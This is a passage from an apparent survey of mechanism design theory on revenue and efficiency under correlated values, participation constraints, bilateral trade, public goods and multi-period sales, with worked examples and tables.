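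Economists have debated whether priors typically satisfy full rank. If the number of types is fixed, and the other bidders have at least as many type profiles as the bidder has types, almost every prior does. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that this conclusion depends on a family of priors that is not convex, so a mixture of two priors in the family can lie outside it. If a family is convex and includes at least one prior under which a bidder's beliefs do not determine its preferences, typical priors in the family do not allow full extraction. Two types with the same beliefs value every bet equally, so the seller cannot use a bet to charge them different amounts.

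### The bets that ex post IR forbids

A low bidder in the example gains nothing from the second-price auction at any profile, so under ex post IR the seller cannot charge it a positive fee, even if the rest of the bet is favourable. The seller could still pay bidders when their rivals report low, but without the matching charge these payments only reduce revenue.

According to *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, by Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, Lopomo proved in 2001 that full extraction is no longer possible in general once a bidder's utility must never be negative. An earlier version of the 2001 work, Lopomo's *Optimality and Robustness of the English Auction* (1995), studied symmetric bidders whose information is positively related. An English auction raises the price until one bidder remains. For such bidders, if the seller sets a minimum price after everyone else has dropped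 out, this auction earns at least as much as any mechanism with ex post incentive compatibility and ex post IR.

Lopomo also considered a weaker restriction, which requires only that losers pay nothing. Some auctions then earn more than the English auction. With two buyers and a large class of distributions, that advantage disappears if a buyer's payment cannot fall when the buyer reports a higher signal. The extra revenue thus depends on letting payments fall as reported signals rise, which few real auctions do.

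Between ex post IR and interim IR there is a range of intermediate conditions, which the two-bidder example makes easy to price. Suppose bidders accept a loss of up to $\ell$ at any profile, provided they expect no loss on average. The seller can start from an auction that breaks ties with a coin toss and charges a high bidder 3/4 against a low rival. It then adds a bet that costs each bidder $\ell$ when its rival reports high. To keep the bet fair for a low bidder, the payout has to be $\ell(1-p)/p$. A rival is high or low with equal probability, so the bets with the two bidders earn

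$$2 \times \tfrac12 \Big(\ell - \frac{1-p}{p}\,\ell\Big) = \frac{2p-1}{p}\,\ell.$$

No DSIC mechanism with the same limit on losses earns more, so $(2p-1)/p$ is the shadow price of the limit until revenue reaches the first-best.

| Probability that values match | Revenue, interim IR | Revenue, ex post IR | Loss bidders must risk for full extraction | Revenue per unit of tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
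| 0.51 | 0.873 | 0.75 | 3.12 | 0.04 |
| 2/3 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Ex post IR appears to reduce revenue the most when correlation is weak, but recovering that revenue would require bets in which bidders risk several times the painting's value. Small bets are enough when correlation is strong, but there is little revenue left to recover.

### The look-ahead auction

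With ex post IR and many bidders, the best auction for correlated values can be complicated. In 2001, Ronen proposed a simple substitute, the *look-ahead auction*. The seller collects all the bids and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to only the highest bidder, at the price that maximizes expected revenue given what the other bids imply about that bidder's value. The auction satisfies DSIC and ex post IR, and it always earns at least half as much as the best auction with both properties.

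The proof splits the optimal auction's revenue into the part from the highest bidder and the part from lower bidders. If the seller cancels all sales to lower bidders, the auction is still DSIC, so the first part is at most what the look-ahead auction earns from its best offer to the highest bidder. By ex post IR, no lower bidder pays more than its value, so the second part is at most the second-highest value. The look-ahead auction can always sell to the highest bidder at that price, so its revenue is also at least as large as the second part. The optimal revenue is therefore at most twice the look-ahead revenue.

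In the correlated example, suppose the lower bid is 1/2. The other bidder's value is 1 with probability 1/3, so the seller would earn 1/3 on average from a price of 1 but earns 1/2 for certain from a price of 1/2, and therefore offers 1/2. If both bids are 1, the seller charges 1. Lavi and Feldman calculate a revenue of 2/3, the same as in the second-price auction and eight ninths of the optimum.

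That figure assumes that a coin toss breaks ties. If ties always go to bidder 1, bidder 2 can be the highest bidder only when its value is 1, so the seller charges it 1. The look-ahead auction then earns the full 3/4. Lopomo's English auction is a look-ahead auction with open bidding, because the bidders who drop out reveal their values before the seller sets the final price. The look-ahead rule is therefore optimal under Lopomo's assumptions, rather than only within a factor of two of optimal.

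Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2018), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, extend the rule to the $k$ highest bidders. The seller uses the remaining bids to update its beliefs about these $k$ bidders, then runs the best auction among them. With $k = 2$, this guarantees the seller at least 60% of the optimal revenue. Dobzinski and Shaulker report that later work raised the guarantee for large $k$ to $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%, and proved that auctions of this kind cannot guarantee more.

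Dobzinski and colleagues also show that lotteries cannot raise the seller's maximum revenue when two bidders compete for one item. The seller can turn any truthful-in-expectation auction into a lottery over deterministic truthful auctions that has the same allocation and payments, and at least one of those auctions must earn as much as the average. With more bidders, lotteries can raise revenue, but the best deterministic auction still earns at least three fifths as much as the best randomized one.

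### How much revenue ex post IR can lose

These guarantees compare simple auctions with the best auction under ex post IR. Lavi and Feldman prove that no constant guarantee exists for ex post IR relative to interim IR. For any positive fraction, there is a distribution for which the best DSIC auction with ex post IR earns less than that fraction of the revenue possible under interim IR. This holds even with two bidders and even if the auction can use lotteries.

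To see how this happens, consider one bidder whose value is at most 1. Suppose the best fixed price earns $r$. A price of $t$ earns $t$ times the probability that the value is at least $t$, so this probability is at most $r/t$. The expected value is therefore at most

$$r + \int_r^1 \frac{r}{t}\,dt = r\Big(1 + \ln\frac1r\Big).$$

An *equal-revenue distribution*, under which every price from $r$ to 1 earns $r$, reaches this limit. With $r = 0.001$, the expected value is about 0.0079, and the best price collects only 13% of it. Suppose there is also a second bidder, whose tiny values are slightly correlated with the first bidder's. The second bidder adds almost nothing to welfare, and under ex post IR its report hardly changes what the seller can earn. But under interim IR with full rank, the seller can offer the first bidder a bet on that report and collect the whole expected value. As $r$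 approaches zero, so does the fraction of this revenue that the seller can earn under ex post IR.

The same calculation gives a positive result. If the highest possible value is 1 and expected welfare exceeds

$$\varphi(\beta) = \frac{e^{\,1 - 1/\beta}}{\beta},$$

then the look-ahead auction earns more than a fraction $\beta$ of expected welfare, and so more than that fraction of the best revenue under interim IR. Lavi and Feldman prove this for any number of bidders by applying the single-bidder bound to the distribution of each bidder's value. They also show that no better guarantee follows from expected welfare alone.

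A seller therefore keeps at least a tenth of the revenue if expected welfare is above 0.0013 times the highest possible value, so a larger loss is possible only when the highest value is hundreds of times the average winning value. If values are spread symmetrically over the range from 0 to the maximum, expected welfare is at least half the maximum, and the seller keeps at least 37%. In the two-bidder example, welfare is 5/6 and the formula guarantees revenue of about 0.48, well below the 2/3 that the look-ahead auction earns. The formula is more useful for identifying distributions that could cause large losses than for estimating the loss in an ordinary auction.

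### Interim IR when full rank fails

Interim IR allows more revenue than ex post IR, but it has no known equivalent of the look-ahead auction. If full rank holds, the seller can use a second-price auction with fees. Albert and colleagues proved that when full rank fails, the best revenue under DSIC may be only a tiny fraction of welfare. No simple rule is known that always comes close to that revenue.

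Lavi and Feldman partly characterize the optimal auction under DSIC and interim IR. It always consists of an auction with ex post IR plus entry fees, where each bidder's fee depends on the other bidders' reports. Once the seller has chosen the underlying auction, a small linear program finds the best fees. Choosing that auction is the difficult part. Lavi and Feldman show that the second-price auction, the look-ahead auction and the best auction under ex post IR are each sometimes the wrong choice.

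With $n$ bidders, the seller can roughly approximate the interim IR optimum by choosing the most profitable of $n+1$ auctions. One is the best auction under ex post IR, and each of the others gives the item to one particular bidder and charges that bidder only the best entry fees. The chosen auction earns more than a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the interim IR optimum, a guarantee too weak to be useful when there are many bidders. In the correlated example, giving the painting to bidder 1 and charging that bidder 1.5 if bidder 2 reports high, and nothing otherwise, earns 3/4.

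Dobzinski and Shaulker explain why a better general rule is unlikely. They measure an allocation rule's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. With full rank, the rule "the highest bidder wins" has a very short program. For some distributions without full rank, every deterministic DSIC auction that earns a fixed fraction of the interim IR optimum needs a program whose length grows as a power of the number of possible profiles, so its allocation rule resembles a list of special cases.

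The proof uses a property called *rigidity*. A set of profiles is rigid if an auction that agrees with the optimal allocation on a fraction $x$ of the set earns at most roughly a fraction $x$ of the optimal revenue. In one construction, about half of the bidders have random values between 1/2 and 1, and the rest have values near zero. One bidder from the second group then receives a random value in the same range as the first group, and the optimal auction sells to that bidder. Nothing in the profile distinguishes this bidder from the many others with high values, so a simple rule will usually pick the wrong one.

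Ex post IR rules out this kind of disorder. The look-ahead auction sells only to the highest bidder and earns at least half the optimal revenue, so the optimal allocation must favour the highest bidder in at least half of any rigid set. Ex post IR is a stricter constraint and lowers revenue, but it makes near-optimal auctions much easier to describe.

### BIC against DSIC when bidders can never lose

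The seller can still benefit from correlation under ex post IR. The constraint prevents the seller from taking money from a bidder who loses a bet, but under BIC the seller can still make bidders risk losing the chance to buy. *The Value of Information Concealment* (Fu, Liaw and colleagues, 2017) shows this for a single buyer and a seller who has a private signal about the buyer's value, perhaps from sales data. If the seller reveals the signal first, it can do no better than set the best price for each signal, which corresponds to DSIC. If it keeps the signal secret until the buyer has reported, the weaker BIC constraint applies. In an auction, another bidder's report serves as the signal.

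In one of their examples, the signal is a string of $h$ random bits. The buyer's positive values come in pairs (3 or 4, 6 or 7, 9 or 10, and so on), and each bit determines which value in its pair is possible. A buyer with value 7 therefore knows the second bit but none of the others. The probabilities follow an equal-revenue distribution, so a seller who reveals the signal earns 1 at any price it might choose.

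A seller who conceals the signal can ask the buyer for its value. If that value is possible under the signal, the seller sells the item for a third of it, and otherwise refuses to sell. An honest buyer with value $v$ always gets the item and gains $\tfrac23 v$. A buyer who names a value from another pair has only an even chance of naming a possible one, so its expected gain is at most $\tfrac12 v$. The buyer therefore does best by being honest, and never pays more than its value. Revenue is a third of the buyer's expected value, which grows without bound as $h$ increases. With 1,000 bits, revenue is nearly 2.5 times what the seller could earn by revealing the signal.

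The other example uses rewards. The signal usually contains no information but occasionally reveals the buyer's exact value. When it is uninformative, the seller charges the buyer its full reported value for a chance of getting the item, and this chance rises with the report. When it is informative, the seller pays a bonus if the report was accurate. The bonus deters the buyer from understating its value. Here too, the ratio between concealed and revealed revenue has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly. When informative signals are very rare, revealing the signal earns the seller about 1. The bound that Fu and colleagues prove for this mechanism exceeds 1 only if the highest possible value is more than 500 million times the lowest.

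Concealing the signal earns at most three times as much as revealing it if two conditions hold. The seller must never pay the buyer, and for each signal the distribution of values must be *regular*, which means that the possible values fill an interval and the virtual value never falls as the value rises. For auctions with several bidders, Fu and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, the look-ahead auction earns at least a fifth of the best revenue possible under BIC and ex post IR.

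Ronen's proof cannot establish this result because, under BIC, a bidder's incentive to be truthful may depend on what it expects to gain when it is not the highest bidder. Cancelling the sales in those cases can remove that incentive. Fu and colleagues instead construct a flow of the kind described earlier. Since a BIC flow cannot vary with the signal, they choose a single flow that gives a good bound for every regular distribution.

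### Whether bidders would accept the bets

Most computer scientists who study correlated values have followed Ronen and imposed ex post IR, mainly because they find Crémer and McLean's fees implausible. Dobzinski and colleagues object that a bidder may have to pay far more than its value in return for an expected gain of zero. Chawla, Fu and Karlin (2018), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization in Interdependent Value Settings*, add that the fees can be numerically unstable and that bidders need to know the prior to judge them. An error in the prior can also turn a fair bet into one that bidders refuse.

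The theorem assumes that bidders are risk neutral and can pay whatever they lose. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports Robert's proof that full extraction fails if either assumption does. In the two-bidder example, if a loss weighs on bidders $k$ times as heavily as an equal gain, the seller must raise the payout by a factor of $k$ to keep a low bidder willing to take part. The bet stops being profitable once $k$ reaches $p/(1-p)$, which is 2 at $p = 2/3$ but only about 1.04 at $p = 0.51$.

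Collusion is also a danger because each bidder's fee depends on the other's report. In the correlated example with $p = 2/3$, two high bidders who tell the truth each lose 1/3. If both report low, each wins half the time at a price of 1/2 and also receives 1/6, for an expected gain of 5/12. The fees therefore triple each bidder's benefit from colluding, from 1/4 in the plain second-price auction to 3/4. If the bidders always report low, the seller earns 1/2 per auction without the fees and 1/6 with them, and at $p = 0.51$ the seller would lose about 11.5 per auction with the fees.

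These objections are strongest when correlation is weak, and they do not justify ex post IR in every case. At $p = 0.9$, a seller could collect the full first-best from bidders willing to risk 0.03 on a painting worth at least 1/2, and bidders would have to weigh losses nine times as heavily as gains before the bets stopped being worth taking. Lavi and Feldman argue that researchers who measure their auctions only against the ex post IR optimum may overlook most of the revenue a seller could obtain. A designer who computes the mechanism can also choose a constraint between the two extremes. Replacing the zero in each ex post IR inequality with $-\ell$, while keeping the interim IR inequalities, gives a linear program for bidders who can afford to lose $\ell$.

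## Theorems on lost trade and lost public goods

An auctioneer who leaves bidders an information rent earns less, but the sale can still take place. When two people trade, both traders' rents have to come out of the gains from trade, which may be too small to cover them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem arises whenever a seller owns the item, the two traders' values are independent, and each value can lie anywhere in an interval, with the two intervals overlapping. Under these conditions, no mechanism that satisfies BIC and interim IR without outside money can ensure trade every time the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. DSIC and ex post IR are stricter, so they rule out efficient trade too. A similar impossibility did not apply to the bridge that cost 6 because each agent had only two possible values.

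### Rents and gains with uniform values

Suppose the buyer's value $b$ and the seller's value $s$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value $b$ trades with probability $b$, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with the slightly higher value $b + \varepsilon$ could imitate this buyer and gain an extra $\varepsilon$ whenever they trade. BIC therefore requires the buyer's expected utility to rise at the rate $b$. Interim IR requires it to start from at least zero, so a buyer with value $b$ must expect at least

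$$\int_0^b t\,dt = \frac{b^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By symmetry, the seller's expected gain must also average at least 1/6. The traders therefore need 1/3 between them, but efficient trade creates only

$$\int_0^1 \int_0^b (b-s)\,ds\,db = \frac16.$$

Somebody else would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

The theorem assumes that utility is linear in money, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds natural examples where efficient trade is possible without this assumption. The theorem also depends on who owns the item at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that two partners who each own half of an item can divide it efficiently. With uniform values, the partners' utilities must then total at least 7/12 on average, and giving the item to the partner who values it more yields an average of 2/3, which is enough.

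### The best trade without a subsidy

How much trade can the two parties keep? Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition, which Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) restate in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, answers this for any independent priors with positive densities. Let $x(s,b)$ be the probability of trade, $F_S$ and $F_B$ the probabilities that each trader's value is at most a given number, and $f_S$ and $f_B$ the densities. Some payments make the trading rule satisfy BIC and interim IR without a deficit exactly when a higher buyer value never lowers that buyer's average chance of trading, a higher seller value never raises that seller's, and

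$$E\big[\big(\Phi_B(b) - \Phi_S(s)\big)\,x(s,b)\big] \ge 0.$$

Here $\Phi_B(b) = b - (1-F_B(b))/f_B(b)$ is the buyer's virtual value, and $\Phi_S(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)$ is the seller's value plus a similar correction for the seller's rent.

With uniform values, $\Phi_B(b) - \Phi_S(s)$ equals $2(b-s) - 1$, so the gain per trade must average at least 1/2. Under efficient trade, it averages only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss in total gains. If the parties trade only when $b - s \ge c$, their average gain is $c + (1-c)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $c = 1/4$. They then trade with probability 9/32, and expected gains are 9/64.

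The shadow price of the budget condition is 1/2 here, so a small subsidy raises expected gains by half the amount of the subsidy. The return falls as the subsidy grows. Covering the full deficit of 1/6 would raise gains only from 9/64 to 1/6, an increase of about 0.026.

A simple sealed-offer auction achieves the 9/64. The buyer and the seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers $\tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}$ and the seller asks $\tfrac23 s + \tfrac14$, so they trade exactly when $b - s \ge \tfrac14$. When they trade, the buyer offers no more than its value and the seller asks no less than its own, so IR holds in every realization without lowering the 9/64.

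Requiring DSIC lowers the expected gains from trade. A posted price $p$ is a take-it-or-leave-it price for both sides, so trade happens if $s \le p \le b$. This has probability $p(1-p)$, and the average gain when trade happens is 1/2 at every price. Expected gains are therefore $p(1-p)/2$, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at $p = 1/2$.

| Constraints | When they trade | Expected gains | Share of first-best |
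|---|---|---|---|
| None (public values) | $b > s$ | 1/6 | 100% |
| BIC, interim IR, budget balance | $b - s \ge 1/4$ | 9/64 | 84% |
| DSIC, ex post IR, strong budget balance | $s \le 1/2 \le b$ | 1/8 | 75% |

### Why DSIC leads to posted prices

The last row of the table is the best possible because of a theorem that Hagerty and Rogerson published in 1987. Every mechanism with DSIC, ex post IR and *strong budget balance*, which means that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, is a posted price or a lottery over posted prices. Hagerty and Rogerson proved this for three classes of trading rules, including deterministic ones, and later work extended it to randomized mechanisms in general. For any given prior, at least one price in a lottery does as well as the lottery's average, so the designer can use a single price.

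Suppose a deterministic mechanism trades when the seller's value is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.4, and also when they are 0.6 and 0.9. No single price lies between the two values in both cases. Under DSIC, the mechanism must also trade when the seller's value is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.9, since lowering the seller's value or raising the buyer's cannot prevent a trade. The buyer then pays at most 0.4, because it could have reported 0.4 and paid no more than that. The seller receives at least 0.6, because it could have reported 0.6 and received at least that much. The mechanism would therefore run a deficit of at least 0.2.

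Budget balance reduces the designer's computational problem to finding one number, the price. Without it, the designer must search over all trading regions in which a higher buyer value or a lower seller value never stops a trade. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) makes the same reduction to a single price for a designer who has to learn from data.

The theorem requires values that fill an interval, so a program that uses a few discrete types can give a misleading answer. Suppose the seller's value is 0 or 0.51 and the buyer's is 0.49 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The following mechanism satisfies DSIC, IR in every realization and strong budget balance.

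| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Chance of trade | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 50/51 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 50/51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | – |

The mechanism captures 99% of the first-best gains, while the best posted price captures 75%. But it no longer works if some sellers have a value such as 0.1, because a seller with that value would have no dominant strategy. That seller would do best to report 0 if the buyer reports 0.49, and 0.51 if the buyer reports 1.

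Rounding values to a grid is safer under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC). Liu and colleagues round seller values up and buyer values down to a common grid, and let both traders report any grid point. A linear program finds the best mechanism on the grid. Applying its trading rule to the rounded values gives a feasible mechanism for the original prior, with gains from trade at least as large as those on the grid. For values between 0 and 1, rounding lowers the first-best gains by at most twice the grid width.

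### Guarantees for any pair of priors

Losses can be larger under other priors than in the uniform case. Liu and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary independent priors, the best mechanism with BIC, interim IR and no expected deficit captures at least half of the first-best gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier results had placed the guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736.

For every price $\alpha \ge 0$ on a unit of the budget, the proof constructs a trading rule whose gains plus $\alpha$ times its budget surplus are at least half of the first-best gains. Duality then implies that some rule achieves at least half of the first-best gains without a deficit. In the examples that approach the bound, the seller has the lowest possible value with positive probability, and the buyer has the highest with positive probability. Trade between these two extreme types produces surplus money,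 which pays for trades that involve only one of them. The optimal mechanism gives up the gains from trade between two intermediate types.

Most earlier guarantees came from the *random-offerer mechanism*, in which a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best guarantee proved for it is $1/e$ of the first-best gains, or about 37%, and in some examples it captures less than 44%. With uniform values, its expected gains from trade are 1/8, the same as under the best posted price.

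Posted prices guarantee no constant fraction of the first-best gains. For example, let both values lie between 0 and some large number $T$, with the buyer's density proportional to $e^{-b}$ and the seller's to $e^{s}$. The buyer's value is then usually low and the seller's usually high. Most of the gains come from rare pairs in which the buyer's value is slightly above the seller's, and such pairs are spread evenly from 0 to $T$. Apart from a constant factor, the first-best gains are at least $T - 2$. A price captures only pairs with one value on each side of it. If $x$ and $y$ are the distances of the two values from the price, these pairs contribute at most

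$$\int_0^\infty\!\int_0^\infty (x+y)\,e^{-x-y}\,dx\,dy = 2.$$

At $T = 20$, no price captures more than a ninth of the gains, and this fraction approaches zero as $T$ grows.

However, the expected gains in this example are only about two billionths of the seller's average value. In *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate how the guarantee depends on $\kappa$, the ratio of the first-best gains to the seller's average value. If the two are equal, the best price always captures at least 54% of the first-best gains. The guarantee is 36% if the gains are a tenth of the seller's average value and 26% if they are a hundredth. For very small $\kappa$, it is roughly $2/\ln(1/\kappa)$. Posted prices therefore fail badly only when the possible gains from trade are tiny relative to the seller's average value.

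For the same reason, they do much better when the measure is *welfare*, the item's value to whoever ends up with it, including the seller if no trade occurs. Lin and colleagues prove that the best posted price always achieves at least 0.738024 of the first-best welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Jiang, Gao and Cai found the same constant independently. Earlier work had narrowed it to between 0.7292 and 0.73805. In the hardest cases, the buyer's value is almost always ordinary but, very rarely, enormous. A low price excludes many sellers who could have traded with the rare buyer, and a high price excludes the ordinary buyer. With uniform values, the loss is much smaller, since a price of 1/2 achieves 94% of the first-best welfare.

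By Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem, 0.738 is also the limit for every mechanism with DSIC, ex post IR and strong budget balance. Relaxing DSIC for one trader is enough to exceed this limit. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives a mechanism that guarantees 0.746, in which the buyer makes an offer subject to a minimum price. The seller still has a dominant strategy, but the buyer's best offer depends on its beliefs. If both traders need only BIC, the best guarantee is about 0.888, according to Babaioff and colleagues.

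When values are correlated, posted prices don't guarantee any constant fraction even of welfare. A mechanism in which the buyer makes the offer guarantees a $1 - 1/e$ fraction of welfare, about 63%. But no mechanism with strong budget balance guarantees a constant fraction of the gains from trade, even if it only has to be BIC.

### Burning money

Weak budget balance lets the mechanism charge the buyer more than it pays the seller. If neither trader benefits from the difference, the mechanism in effect burns that money. This is wasteful in two cases. Under BIC with independent values, the designer can rearrange the payments so that the seller receives everything the buyer pays, without lowering either trader's expected utility. Under DSIC without lotteries, for any mechanism that burns money, there is a posted price that produces trade whenever that mechanism does.

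Babaioff and colleagues show that randomized DSIC mechanisms are different. Return to the pairs (0, 0.49) and (0.51, 1), with the seller's value first, but let values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A lottery over posted prices cannot trade with probability more than 1/2 at both pairs, because no price suits both. Suppose a mechanism instead trades with probability $x$ at each pair and with certainty at (0, 1). At (0, 1), the buyer can get the item with probability $x$ by reporting 0.49, at a price of 0.49. The mechanism can charge it the full value of 1 only for the remaining probability $1 - x$. The seller must receive 0.51 for the first part and nothing for the rest. There is no deficit if

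$$0.49x + (1-x) \ge 0.51x,$$

so $x$ can be as high as $1/1.02$, or 98%.

This mechanism burns the entire gain at the two original pairs. For example, it cannot pay a seller with value 0 anything when the buyer reports 0.49, because sellers with slightly higher values, who do not trade in that case, would also report 0. The traders do keep the entire gain at (0, 1).

Babaioff and colleagues extend this to a long chain of prices. Two neighbouring prices correspond to a pair of values like (0, 0.49), where the mechanism burns almost all of the gain. When the traders' values are two steps apart, they keep more than half of the gain. The designer can space the prices so that every positive trading probability stays above 1/2, however long the chain. A posted price can serve at most three of these overlapping two-step intervals. If almost all the gains come from many such intervals in equal amounts,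 the money-burning mechanism captures a large share of them, while a posted price captures almost none.

The advantage has no upper limit, even with independent values and without counting the burned money as a benefit. It also holds for each trader separately, so one trader's improvement does not come at the other's expense. With independent values, welfare cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.355, because a posted price already guarantees 0.738 of the first-best. There is no such limit when values are correlated.

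Even so, money burning cannot guarantee a constant fraction of the first-best gains. In the two-pair example, the chance of trade had to be higher at (0, 1) than at the other pairs. If the first-best gains come from many pairs with small individual gains, trading often at those pairs forces the average trading probability to keep rising for pairs further apart, until it would have to exceed 1. Babaioff and colleagues use this argument to construct independent priors for which every DSIC mechanism with ex post IR and no deficit captures an arbitrarily small fraction of the gains, even if burned money counts toward the gains. A similar argument with correlated priors gives the same result for welfare.

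### Paying for efficient trade

A designer with outside money can keep every efficient trade and accept a deficit. With DSIC and ex post IR, the designer essentially has to use the VCG mechanism, in which the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, so the deficit equals the gain from trade. With uniform values the deficit averages 1/6 but can be as high as 1, which matters to a public agency or clearing house with a fixed budget.

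Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, ask how far the worst case falls if ex post IR is relaxed to interim IR while trade stays efficient and truth-telling stays dominant. The designer can then add a charge to each trader that depends only on the other's report, provided it averages no more than zero. In the uniform case, the best charges are

$$\left(\tfrac12 - s\right)^+ - \tfrac18 \ \text{ for the buyer} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(b - \tfrac12\right)^+ - \tfrac18 \ \text{ for the seller},$$

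where $(z)^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The deficit becomes

$$(b-s)^+ - \left(\tfrac12-s\right)^+ - \left(b-\tfrac12\right)^+ + \tfrac14 \le \tfrac14.$$

At $b = 1$ and $s = 0$, the deficit falls from 1 to 1/4. But the designer now also pays when no trade occurs. At $b = 0.4$ and $s = 0.6$, for example, each trader receives 1/8, so the deficit rises from 0 to 1/4. The average deficit is still 1/6.

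These charges violate ex post IR. For example, a buyer with value 0 who meets a seller with value 0.1 pays 0.275 without trading. Traders who could leave after seeing the result would refuse to pay, and the designer would lose its protection against large deficits.

No other charges do better. Suppose the two values always added up to 1. Each value would still be uniform on its own, so each charge would still average at most zero, but the gains from trade would average 1/4. The deficit would therefore average at least 1/4, which is impossible if it is below 1/4 at every profile. Le and colleagues prove a general version of this argument by linear-programming duality. For any independent priors, the lowest possible worst-case deficit with one buyer and one seller is

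$$\int \min\{1 - F_B(p),\, F_S(p)\}\,dp,$$

which is the highest average gain from trade under any correlation between the two values.

| Constraints on efficient trade | Worst-case deficit | Average deficit |
|---|---|---|
| DSIC, ex post IR | 1 | 1/6 |
| DSIC, interim IR | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| BIC, interim IR | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Under BIC, the designer can smooth out the remaining variation and pay exactly 1/6 every time.

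The subsidy matters less in large markets. With $n$ buyers and $n$ sellers whose values are uniform, the average total deficit and the lowest possible worst-case deficit both approach 1/4 as $n$ grows. The gains from trade grow in proportion to $n$, so the deficit becomes a negligible share of them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their value

Ex ante IR can remove the need for a subsidy, because the mechanism can charge each trader up to their expected gain. Jagadeesan and Tordjman proved in 2025 that, under ex ante IR, a DSIC mechanism can achieve efficient trade without ever running a deficit if the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's.

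Le and colleagues find the exact condition, which is that the first-best gains average at least half of the worst-case deficit under interim IR. The uniform case satisfies it, since the gains average 1/6 and half of the worst-case deficit is 1/8. If the designer raises each trader's charge in the previous mechanism by 1/8, the deficit is never positive and each trader still expects to gain 1/24. The condition also holds whenever the buyer's average value is at least as high as the seller's.

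The condition can fail if the buyer usually values the item less than the seller does. For example, let the buyer's density be $2(1-b)$ and the seller's $2s$. Expected gains from trade are then 1/30, and the worst-case deficit under interim IR is 1/12. The two traders can contribute at most 1/15 between them, so the designer must still be ready to cover a deficit of 1/60. This shortfall comes from requiring DSIC. Under BIC, the designer can balance the budget exactly at every profile, so efficient trade is always possible with ex ante IR.

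### Public goods with many agents

More participants make trade in private goods more efficient, but they make the provision of public goods less efficient. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if the cost of a public good grows in proportion to the number of agents, the probability of providing it can fall to zero even when it is almost certainly worth providing. This holds for every mechanism that satisfies BIC and interim IR and covers the cost from the agents' payments.

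Suppose $n$ agents have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, for a park that costs $0.4n$. Their average value is close to 0.5 when $n$ is large, so building is almost always efficient. But, as with the boat, agents can understate their values and rely on the others to pay. By the same reasoning as for the buyer, the most that an agent with value $v_i$ can contribute on average, after its rent, is its virtual value $2v_i - 1$. If $x$ is the probability of building at each profile, covering the cost requires

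$$E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n (2v_i - 1)\,x\Big] \ge 0.4n\,E[x].$$

The average virtual value must therefore be at least 0.4 in the cases where the agents build. Virtual values have a mean of zero, and with many agents their average is almost always close to zero, so such cases are rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of building with $n$ agents is at most $1/(0.48n)$. With 100 agents, this is about 2%, although building is efficient in more than 99.9% of cases.

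If the same agents committed before learning their values, they could build the park whenever it is worthwhile. Le and colleagues show that, under ex ante IR, a DSIC mechanism can provide a public good efficiently without ever running a deficit if the agents' total expected value exceeds the cost. Here the total expected value is $0.5n$, which exceeds the cost of $0.4n$.

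## Theorems on sales over several periods

The agents who shared a park did best when they committed before learning their values. A buyer who signs up for a series of purchases is partly in that position, because it knows what today's item is worth to it but not next week's. The seller can charge a fee today for next week's item, up to the item's expected value, and leave the buyer no information rent on it. Interim IR allows this fee, but ex post IR forbids it because the item may turn out to be worth less than the buyer paid.

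### Two flights

*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) illustrates the problem with an airline and a business traveller. The airline sells one flight this week and one next week. The traveller values each flight at 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the other, and learns each value only in the week of the flight. The highest possible revenue is as follows.

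| Constraint | Revenue | A contract that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante IR | 3 | 3 for both flights, signed before either value is known |
| Interim IR | 2.5 | 1 for this week's flight, plus 1.5 now for next week's |
| Ex post IR | 2.25 | Next week's price depends on this week's report |
| Ex post IR, separate sales | 2 | 1 for each flight |

The second contract violates ex post IR because a traveller who values both flights at 1 pays 2.5 for them. If the airline were selling only next week's flight, a fixed price would be the best it could do under ex post IR. With two flights, it can do better by using next week's terms as a reward.

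The airline asks the traveller to report the value of this week's flight and charges that amount for it. Next week's price is 2 after a report of 1 and 0.5 after a report of 2. A traveller with value 2 who tells the truth gains nothing this week but expects to gain $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ next week. Reporting 1 instead would gain 1 this week and nothing next week. A traveller with value 1 who reports 2 loses 1 this week and expects to gain 1 next week. Neither type gains by lying, and a truthful traveller never pays more than a flight is worth. The airline earns 2 on average from the low type and 2.5 from the high type.

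Instead of charging an upfront fee, the airline promises a cheap flight next week. Leaving the high type a rent of 1 would cost the airline 1 this week but only 0.5 next week, because next week's lower price also sells the flight to a traveller who values it at 1 and would not have paid 2.

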